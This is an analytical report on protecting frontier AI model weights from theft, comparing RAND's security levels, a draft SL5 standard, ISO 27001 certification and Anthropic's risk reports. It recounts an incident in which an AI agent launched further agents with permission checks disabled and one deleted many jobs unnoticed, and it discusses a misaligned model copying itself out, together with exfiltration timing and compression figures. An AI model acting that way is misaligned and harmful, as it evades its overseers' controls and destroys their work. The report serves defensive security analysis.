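RAND based the scores on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, among them 6 government security specialists, 6 from the security industry and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, 8 of whom worked in information security. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on drafts of the combined scores, and finally discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead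 of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The researchers discarded claims that evidence contradicted, such as one that criminals could not carry out an attack they had already carried out several times.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but much less about physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence and the abilities of states. The scores are therefore least certain for states, the attackers that matter most here. Most experts agreed that little was known about AI-specific attacks.

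RAND gives several reasons why the scores may be too low. States may have methods that no outside expert knows of, and several of the national security experts said the public never learns of the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks. The analysis also assumes a foreign state that wants to remain undetected. A developer would find it much harder to resist its own country's intelligence service, which could use its legal powers or send officers to the building.

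### From SL1 to SL5

Each of the five security levels (SL) corresponds to the operational capacity (OC) with the same number. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop an OC3 operation. The wording for SL5 is weaker and requires only that one "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority state operations.

For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of the measures it considers the minimum for reaching that level. It generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the vector that the measure defends against. SL3 may therefore lack a specific defence against a method that gives criminals a 15 per cent chance of success. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly so that one defence would still work if another failed.

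The benchmarks are cumulative. SL1 relies mainly on the protections that come with modern cloud platforms. SL2 requires good practice throughout the company but doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that attackers may already have unauthorized access, so it restricts how its own staff can use the weights. At SL4, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. SL5 requires complete isolation of the stored weights, and the developer must be willing to let a service fail if repairing it would weaken security.

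The required number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through 25 per cent, four 6 per cent and eight 0.4 per cent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker need only recruit that person to get past them.

The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. It is hard to tell which view is closer to the truth, because there is no public record of a top-priority state operation against a well-protected AI developer. RAND describes the benchmarks as a guide for security teams and explicitly not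 as a standard.

### SL3 in 262 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is much closer to a standard. It specifies SL3 as 262 controls against organised crime and insider threats. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US government agencies and their suppliers use.

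Many NIST controls contain blanks to be filled in. One requires an organisation to screen staff before giving them access and again at intervals the organisation sets. A version of the controls adapted for a particular purpose can fill in such blanks, add guidance and select the relevant controls, so it can be far more specific than the generic Annex A of ISO 27001.

The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for these attackers. The figure of 31 doesn't follow directly from the 2024 scores, in which 29 vectors scored above 1 for OC3 and only 13 scored 4 or 5. RAND has presumably since revised the list of vectors, the scores or the threshold.

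RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them step by step, with a target of 6 to 12 months. The time needed will depend on what the developer already has in place. A developer that expects to finish a much more capable model in a year could start now and, if it meets that target, have the controls in place before the weights exist.

SL3 is not designed to stop states, but it should make their work harder. In the 2024 scores, 18 vectors have a 4 or 5 for OC4, and 13 of those also have a 4 or 5 for OC3, so criminals and states share most of the easiest routes. A state would use these routes with more skill and could try five others, including eavesdropping and the large-scale use of zero-days. A developer that has closed the shared routes forces a state to spend more and perhaps to use methods it would rather save for other targets.

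### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for the highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from AI developers, data centre companies and government. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which carries a disclaimer that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

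The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 (March 2026) therefore concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and specialised chips. It covers 43 controls from ten families of the NIST catalogue. For each control, it reproduces NIST's text, fills in blanks where necessary and adds guidance for SL5. These 43 are only part of what SL5 would require. Later versions will build on the US Defense Department's existing requirements for classified cloud systems.

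The standard assumes an OC5 attacker. Besides the weights, it protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data going into the model, and the model's output. Thiergart and colleagues also treat the AI itself as a possible insider, since a misaligned model might try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. This draft of the standard has no measures specifically for that case, but many of the defences against states would also apply to it.

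#### Networks

Developers would train and run their most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Machines on that network with direct access to the weights would sit in separate "weight enclaves" that run only tested and digitally signed programs. Researchers could experiment freely elsewhere on the network but couldn't open an interactive programming session inside an enclave.

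Each enclave has to be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. To move a complete set of weights to another building, a developer has to carry it on encrypted storage devices. This could seriously hinder training one model across several data centres, where machines normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one physical delivery a day, but they call this speculative.

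#### Buildings and staff

The buildings follow an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety rules require them, and pairs of interlocking doors that let in one person at a time. The machines that process protected models stand in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

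The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Important operations on the weights also need two people's approval, so a state would have to recruit both or deceive one. Staff at every level fill in a detailed background questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months.

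A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Since OC5 attackers score 5 for every vector in the human intelligence category, this is one of the most important gaps in the draft.

#### Chips and incoming data

The draft requires AI chips that keep their contents secret even from the computer they are installed in, resist physical tampering and run only approved programs. Current chips don't meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and makers of commercial AI chips don't claim their products can withstand physical attack. Chip designers have to plan such features years ahead, so AI developers need to request them well in advance.

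Data from outside must first go to a separate staging area, because an attacker could hide content in it that manipulates the model. Automatic filters screen it there, and people review what the filters flag. According to the draft, no existing filter reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires developers to fund research into better filters, but that research may not succeed.

### SL5 for a model in constant use

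Complete isolation conflicts with serving customers online. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". It believed nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark keeps the weights on an isolated network "except for production use", which means serving paying customers.

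Thiergart and colleagues resolve the conflict by keeping the public off the SL5 network. One NIST control covers how an organisation separates its publicly accessible machines from the rest of its network. They mark it "not applicable" for SL5 because the SL5 network has no such machines. They are thinking mainly of a developer that uses its best model for AI research inside the company, and they expect such a model to be worth more there than as a product. The developer could still sell access to weaker models from a less protected network. This plan may be realistic, but it doesn't provide a way to run a popular chatbot at SL5.

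RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that companies can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities today, designed specifically for running finished models. Hardware would force data to flow in one direction, and mathematical proofs would show that critical parts behave as designed. But RAND concedes that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make such facilities unsuitable for many purposes. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes.

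The newer proposal contradicts the 2024 report less than it seems to, because it covers a much narrower use. A defence ministry might accept a model that few people can access and that rarely changes, but a company with millions of customers and frequent software updates probably couldn't.

Better hardware might narrow the gap. In 2024 RAND recommended developing special devices that would hold the weights and expose only the functions a model needs to answer requests. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, discusses building weight protection into hardware for uses where confidential computing would not be secure enough. It also calls protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. SL5 may therefore be achievable within a few years for models with few, carefully chosen users, but the case that a model open to the public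 could reach it still rests mostly on hopes for future devices.

### The record of thefts and leaks

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by international experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have been confirmed between then and early October 2026.

The best-known losses of model weights are still the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak, and the press described the model as approaching GPT-4 in performance. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in, so they are not evidence of what states can do.

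The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the record is short and some thefts may go unnoticed. RAND notes that most intrusions by states and similarly persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, so a theft in 2024 or 2025 could still be unknown.

### Copying a model without its files

A state or a company can also gain much of a model's ability without obtaining the weight files. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of requests and trains another model on its answers. The second model has different weights but learns to respond in similar ways. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version.

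US authorities accuse Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies used intermediaries to hide their identity and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

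Some of the details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, or mixed up the dates. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on every item in their lists, though it doesn't disprove the general accusation.

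Protecting the weight files does not prevent distillation, because distillers train their model on answers that the developer itself sends out. A strict limit on outgoing data might not help either, because five billion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 20 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of a 2-terabyte weight file. The answers also leave through the same channel as those to paying customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, and share information with one another and with cloud companies.

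In 2024 RAND gave distillation a score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5, but warned that the method could change very rapidly. If the advisory is broadly right, those scores now look low. A distilled model is still an imperfect substitute for the original. It may match the answers its makers collected but do worse on other problems, and the copying has to be repeated for each new model. A state that wanted the complete model would still have a reason to steal the weights.

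A state could also steal the research ideas behind a model instead of its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Such methods can leak through a conversation at a conference or a glance at a screen, and the experts they consulted considered spying through human sources the greatest danger. A developer could protect its weights at SL4 and still leak the knowledge of how to make them. A state with this knowledge would have to pay for its own training run, but it could also use what it learned to build the next model.

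## How much of that protection does an ISO 27001 certificate cover?

ISO/IEC 27001 requires almost nothing that is specific to RAND's higher security levels. It lets an organisation decide whether to adopt most of those protections, so two AI developers could hold certificates that look the same even if one has nearly all of the protections and the other has none.

### Ten protections compared

The ten protections in the table come from RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5 and from the draft SL5 standard. "Optional" means the protection would fit under one of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO 27001, but the organisation decides whether it needs that control and how strict to make it. "Not mentioned" means no title in the annex fits, although the organisation could still add the protection. The last column gives a much weaker measure that an auditor could accept if it matched the organisation's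 own risk assessment.

| Protection | ISO 27001 | Weaker measure that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies of the weights, all on closely monitored systems | Not mentioned | A list of where the copies are |
| A second person's approval for each access to the weights | Optional (privileged access rights) | One approval by a manager, reviewed once a year |
| A network with no outside connection | Optional (segregation of networks) | A firewall between the office and the servers |
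| A cap on how much data can leave the network | Optional (data leakage prevention) | Software that scans outgoing email |
| Encryption keys held in tamper-resistant hardware | Optional (cryptography) | Keys in a protected file on a server |
| In-depth vetting of staff, repeated regularly | Optional (screening) | A check of references before hiring |
| Inspection of chips, servers and software for tampering | Optional (supplier security) | A questionnaire and a clause in the contract |
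| Only approved programs on machines that hold the weights | Optional (software installation) | A rule that only administrators install software |
| Racks shielded against radio signals | Not mentioned | A locked server room |
| Test attacks by a team with a state's skills | Not mentioned | A regular scan for known weaknesses |

ISO 27001 requires none of the ten. It requires only that an organization have a system for managing security and give a reason for each Annex A control it leaves out. The reason can often be a single sentence.

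Most of the optional rows give less assurance than they seem to, because the two measures in each row give very different protection. For example, a developer could truthfully mark the control for separating networks as implemented with either a firewall or a complete break in the connection. RAND can specify such details for every developer in its SL3 controls, while ISO 27001 leaves each developer to decide them.

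### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The standard leaves these choices open because it does not specify which attackers to defend against or how much risk is acceptable. Each organisation applies its own criteria for accepting risks.

Suppose two developers each estimate a 5 per cent yearly chance that a state steals their weights. The first accepts at most 1 per cent for a loss this severe, so it must add protection until its estimate falls to that level. The second accepts up to 10 per cent and can leave its protection as it is. An auditor who checks whether each developer followed its own rules would pass both. A third developer might estimate the risk at 0.5 per cent because it has never heard of such a theft. The auditor could question that estimate but would struggle to disprove it, since there is no useful record of thefts by states.

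This flexibility is useful because hardly any of the organisations that use ISO 27001 need shielded racks. If the standard required protection against a top-priority state operation, most of them would have to give up their certificates. The flexibility becomes a problem when someone treats a certificate that suits a consultancy as evidence about the security of a target that intelligence services may badly want.

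### An ISMS designed for weights

Defenders of ISO 27001 can reply that it would let a developer require every protection in the table. The developer could set the scope of its ISMS to cover every machine that stores or loads the weights, including training clusters, backups and rented servers. In its risk assessment, it could name a standard state operation (OC4) as an attacker and accept only a low risk of theft. The standard allows controls from any source, so the developer could list all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls in its Statement of Applicability, along with those from the SL5 draft. An auditor who then found that someone had opened the weights without a second person's approval could record a nonconformity.

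This reply is right about what the standard permits. RAND thinks that existing security frameworks "lay strong foundations" for security plans, although it sees a need for shared definitions of attackers and outcomes. A developer with a working ISMS already has people who are responsible for risks, keep records and follow up on overdue fixes, and it would need them at SL4 too.

Even for this ideal certificate, an auditor could check whether two people approved each access in a sample, but ISO 27001 has no test of whether all the controls together would stop a state attacker. The developer could also raise the level of risk it accepts a year later, record the decision properly and remain certified. Customers might never find out, because the certificate states its scope but not which attackers the developer planned for or how much risk it accepts.

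A developer could solve the last problem by publishing all three. Leading developers publish much less about the certificates they advertise. OpenAI lists the products its ISO 27001 certificate covers. Google's certificate likewise covers services it sells, such as Google Cloud and Google Workspace. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 Type II and Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR scheme, but gives no scope for any of them.

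### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out

Developers' own statements can be more informative than their certificates because some name attackers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, includes a tier of protection called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company activated in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Its security measures aim to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

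ASL-3 covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders and broad state campaigns that don't single out Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing. The standard therefore leaves out most of RAND's OC4 category and all of OC5.

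Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons laboratories, for instance, may learn little from a chatbot. But this argument is about what a state could do with the model, not whether Anthropic could prevent the theft. It also looks weaker for Mythos 5, a 2026 model that Anthropic offers only to invited users because of its skill at cyberattacks.

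Anthropic classes insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no access to these systems, even for a limited time. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access, so an engineer with no skill at spying counts as sophisticated if the job allows such a request. ASL-3 therefore leaves out sophisticated insiders, the employees who could most easily take the weights, although Anthropic still applies controls to them, such as requiring a second person's approval.

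Anthropic introduced this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this change to a footnote a minor revision in its policy changelog, but it means that the standard no longer covers an engineer who sells the weights for money without state involvement.

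RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insiders, so a developer could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

Critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the corporate spies ASL-3 is meant to stop would include any working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. All three companies run Claude models on their cloud platforms, so some of their staff may be able to reach machines that hold the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access and protection against insiders. It could also argue that cloud staff with such access are sophisticated insiders, whom the standard doesn't cover. But then the standard would not cover many people whom Anthropic neither hired nor vetted.

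Anthropic's specification of ASL-3 has since become more like ISO 27001. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that earlier versions of the policy defined the tier partly by lists of required controls, which the company found "overly rigid". It kept the goals but dropped the lists. Anthropic can now more easily replace a poor control with a better one, but outsiders can no longer compare its practice with a fixed list. Unlike ISO 27001, ASL-3 still specifies which attackers it is meant to stop.

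The February report also says that Anthropic has tried to align its security programme broadly with ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, and has extended them to deal with risks specific to AI. That is a sensible use of a general standard, but it also means that Anthropic did not consider ISO 27001 sufficient for weights.

An ISO 27001 auditor would have little reason to object to ASL-3 excluding certain attackers if management had properly accepted the risk. Anthropic can therefore hold a valid certificate while openly stating that its protection does not extend to those attackers.

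### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and includes an appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the report for security specialists.

Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks remained out of scope. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet withstand such attackers. Its admission about itself is unusually credible, because a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness. Its claim about other developers carries less weight, since it presumably can't inspect their systems.

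The appendix gives three reasons why the problem may get worse. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more ways in. Better models may help attackers faster than defenders can improve. And as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to copy a model through its answers (distillation), stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

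The August report names the same ten security controls as the February one, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic may have strengthened them since February, but the list can't show that. Anthropic also removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, and according to the summary, readers can't tell which six. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing the gaps could help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the caveats are.

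The report describes an incident in which such controls failed. An employee assigned an open-ended task to an AI agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, and the company noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. A program that quietly copied files on the same cluster might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

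No certificate contains this sort of detail, but the report is Anthropic's account of itself. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request an outside review of these reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request one for this report.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah published Reuters' account of the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

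In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security. Rosen said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against a state such as China requires. In her view, better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

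Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This lack of access seriously weakens any attempt to assign a precise security level, because much of SL3 concerns what happens inside the network, such as which employees can read the weights and who approves their requests. An outsider has to infer this from published documents and interviews, and may well miss both good and bad controls.

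The objection matters most for whether Anthropic is exactly at SL3 or slightly below it. It matters much less for theft by a state, because Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not withstand the most capable attackers, and its reviewers agree. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting mainly of the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of models that developers use internally, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but it may rely on much the same public information.

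OpenAI and Anthropic both held ISO 27001 certificates, but people still debated whether the companies had reached a security level designed to stop criminals. Someone could argue that they had not without claiming that the certificates were invalid.

### How much a certificate changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *R* mean that a developer could resist a state's attempt to steal its weights, and *C* that it holds an ISO 27001 certificate. Then

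odds of *R* after seeing the certificate = odds of *R* before × P(*C* | *R*) / P(*C* | not *R*).

P(*C* | *R*) is the probability that a developer able to resist an attack by a state is certified, and P(*C* | not *R*) is the same probability for a developer unable to resist one. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the reader learns nothing about *R* from the certificate, however demanding the audit was.

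For leading AI developers, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, because business customers expect a certificate from all of them. Suppose 99 per cent of developers that could resist a state are certified, and 95 per cent of those that couldn't. The ratio is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who gives a developer a 5 per cent chance of resisting a state has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526. Learning that the developer is certified multiplies those odds by 1.04, giving 0.0548, or a probability of 5.2 per cent. Someone who starts at 30 per cent ends at 30.9 per cent.

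The certificate would be much better evidence if developers with weak protection seldom had one:

| Share of developers unable to resist a state that are certified | Probability of resisting a state, given a certificate (5 per cent before) |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5.2% |
| 80 per cent | 6.1% |
| 50 per cent | 9.4% |
| 10 per cent | 34% |

These shares are invented, but based on the public record, the first row seems closest to reality. Anthropic is certified, yet it says it could not withstand the most capable state attackers and believes its competitors could not either. For the last row to be accurate, certifiers would have to refuse nine out of ten developers that could not withstand these attackers, and they have no grounds to do so under ISO 27001.

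Several certificates together add little. If four credentials each had the same ratio and were independent, they would raise the probability from 5 to only 5.8 per cent. Even that figure is too high because the audits overlap, and an auditor for one scheme may look at the same access records and policies as an auditor for another.

A missing certificate can be more informative than a certificate. With the shares above, 1 per cent of developers that could resist a state lack a certificate, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Learning that a developer has no certificate therefore lowers the probability that it could resist a state from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. This inference would not apply to a developer with no outside customers, which might have excellent security and no reason to pay for an audit.

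An admission of weakness changes the odds even more. If half of the developers that couldn't resist a state said so publicly, and only 2 per cent of those that could resist one wrongly said the same, the probability that a developer making this admission could resist a state would fall from 5 to 0.2 per cent. A buyer can therefore learn more about a developer's protection against theft by a state from one frank paragraph in its risk report than from all its certificates. Evidence that could raise the probability by a similar factor is harder to get, because it would have to come from a test that weak developers usually fail, such as a realistic simulated attack.

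### What a certificate does support

A certificate can be stronger evidence for more modest claims. Suppose half of small software suppliers handle basic security well. If 60 per cent of those suppliers and 20 per cent of the others are certified, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a certificate raises the probability that a supplier handles basic security well from 50 to 75 per cent. Nobody has measured these shares either, but such a difference is plausible because auditors check directly whether an organisation knows what information it holds, reviews who can access it and corrects the faults it finds.

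Such routines also block some of the easy ways into an AI developer's systems that both criminals and states use. The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone is responsible for these routines, provided it covers those systems.

The certificate also gives some support to claims about suppliers and incidents. Annex A includes controls for choosing and monitoring suppliers, and for preparing for incidents and learning from them. An organisation can in principle leave these controls out, but one that buys software and handles customer data would find that hard to justify to an auditor.

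In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. According to the security summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody reached the weights or customer data.

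Supplier controls are supposed to prevent contractors from gaining access they shouldn't have, and incident procedures are supposed to shorten the response when they do. Anthropic's quick response suggests that its procedures worked once it knew there was a problem, but the contractors had already had access for much longer than Anthropic took to remove them.

For weights, the time before anyone notices a theft matters most. A thief who had to copy a 2-terabyte file within 90 minutes would need a connection of about 3 gigabits a second, and a transfer that fast might well set off an alarm. A thief who went unnoticed for two weeks would need only 13 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, and would have the whole file before the incident team was called, too late to contain the theft.

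## Which controls protect the weight file itself?

Most controls on model weights either make the files hard for an intruder to reach or make them slow to copy out. But the developer's servers must be able to read the weights to run the model, so every control leaves some way in, and a capable thief will look for it.

### Few copies in a central store

Many other protections depend on the developer knowing where its weights are. From SL2 upwards, RAND's 2024 benchmarks therefore allow weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, the developer keeps them in a small number of centrally managed places. It may have separate copies for training, research and customer use, but employees can't make more. The machines that store the weights don't run less secure software or serve other companies.

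Keeping weights off researchers' laptops mainly hinders opportunists and prevents accidents. A criminal who takes over a laptop finds no weights on it, and a researcher can't upload a file by mistake if the file isn't there. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

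Suppose each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of being exposed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is exposed that year is 4.9 per cent with 5 copies and 63 per cent with 100.

Central storage slows research mostly by making people wait. Someone who wants to try an idea on last month's checkpoint has to request a place on an approved machine instead of copying the file to a convenient one. The control fails when people forget about a copy. For instance, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) mentions that insecure backups can defeat the protection of a running model. Central storage also doesn't protect the copies in the memory of inference servers.

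### Encryption and its keys

Encryption makes the stored file unreadable without a key. RAND asks for 256-bit encryption from SL2 upwards. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so while the file is in storage, the developer can concentrate on protecting those 32 bytes instead of the 2-terabyte file.

The best place for such a key is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and never outputs its master key. In a common arrangement, one key encrypts the weights, and the HSM's master key encrypts that key. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted key to the HSM, which checks the server's permission and returns the decrypted key.

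Encrypting the weight file with a key kept in a hardware security module (HSM) stops someone who steals a disk or a backup, or a cloud employee who can read the storage system but can't use the HSM. It hardly slows research, because a server decrypts the file only when it loads the model. The larger drawback is that the owner could lose the key and be unable to use the file. RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any recovery system for keys, since a thief could use it too. A developer that followed this rule would have to accept a small risk of locking itself out of a very expensive model.

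Encryption does not protect the weights from anyone who controls a server that is allowed to request the key, because the server has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size.

### Approval by a second person

Under the approval system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says the system makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights, and leaves its security team with less to monitor.

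The system works best against a thief with one stolen account or one bribed employee. If a state controls two employees, the protection depends largely on who chooses the approver. Suppose 50 employees can approve one another's requests and two of them work for the state. The two agents can approve each other every time if requesters choose their own approvers. If the system instead chooses at random from the other 49 employees, each request from one agent has about a 2 per cent chance of going to the other, and otherwise an honest colleague sees it.

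The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces NIST's guidance, which suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. The draft also requires one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group. It suggests enforcing two-person approval cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither approver's part works alone.

Researchers must wait for approval whenever they need direct access, and the delay is worst at night or during an urgent repair. The control fails if approvers get used to saying yes. Approvers also see only the stated reason, and can't tell whether a colleague will copy the file once access begins. Servers that load weights automatically need separate rules, because nobody can approve every restart by hand. In 2025 Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so its controls evidently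 had some exceptions or bypasses at the time.

### Interfaces that don't reveal the weights

Few employees need direct access to the weights, so RAND's SL3 benchmark lets authorised users work with them only through software designed to make copying difficult. For example, a researcher might submit a test, and a server with access to the weights would run it and return the scores. The software would have no command that returns the weight file. It should be small and use as little outside code as possible, because an attacker might exploit any extra function.

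Such interfaces hinder dishonest employees and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. They may also help settle a dispute among the experts RAND consulted. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unrealistic or not worthwhile. RAND argues that good interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity, presumably because researchers who can work through an interface have less need for direct access.

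The burden on researchers depends on the kind of research. Running a standard test through an interface is easy, but studying how a model works internally is harder because it requires access to the weights or to the intermediate results of the calculation. In the weight enclaves of the draft SL5 standard, researchers who now change a line of code and rerun an experiment within a minute would have to wait until someone had tested and signed each new version.

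An interface can also leak information through combinations of requests that are individually harmless. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy they discuss is to allow only operations verified to be safe both separately and together, though this could make the developer's own software considerably more complicated.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so the minimum time to copy it out, in seconds, is 16 trillion divided by the limit in bits per second.

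| Outgoing data rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Tests in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggest that compression can cut these times by a factor of more than 16. A developer should therefore set its limit with a wide safety margin.

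A longer transfer gives the developer more chances to notice it. If monitoring has probability *p* of detecting the transfer each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues use this simple model too. With a 10 per cent daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 4.4 hours succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and one who needs 18.5 days succeeds 14 per cent of the time. If the monitoring can't detect the transfer at all, the limit only delays the theft.

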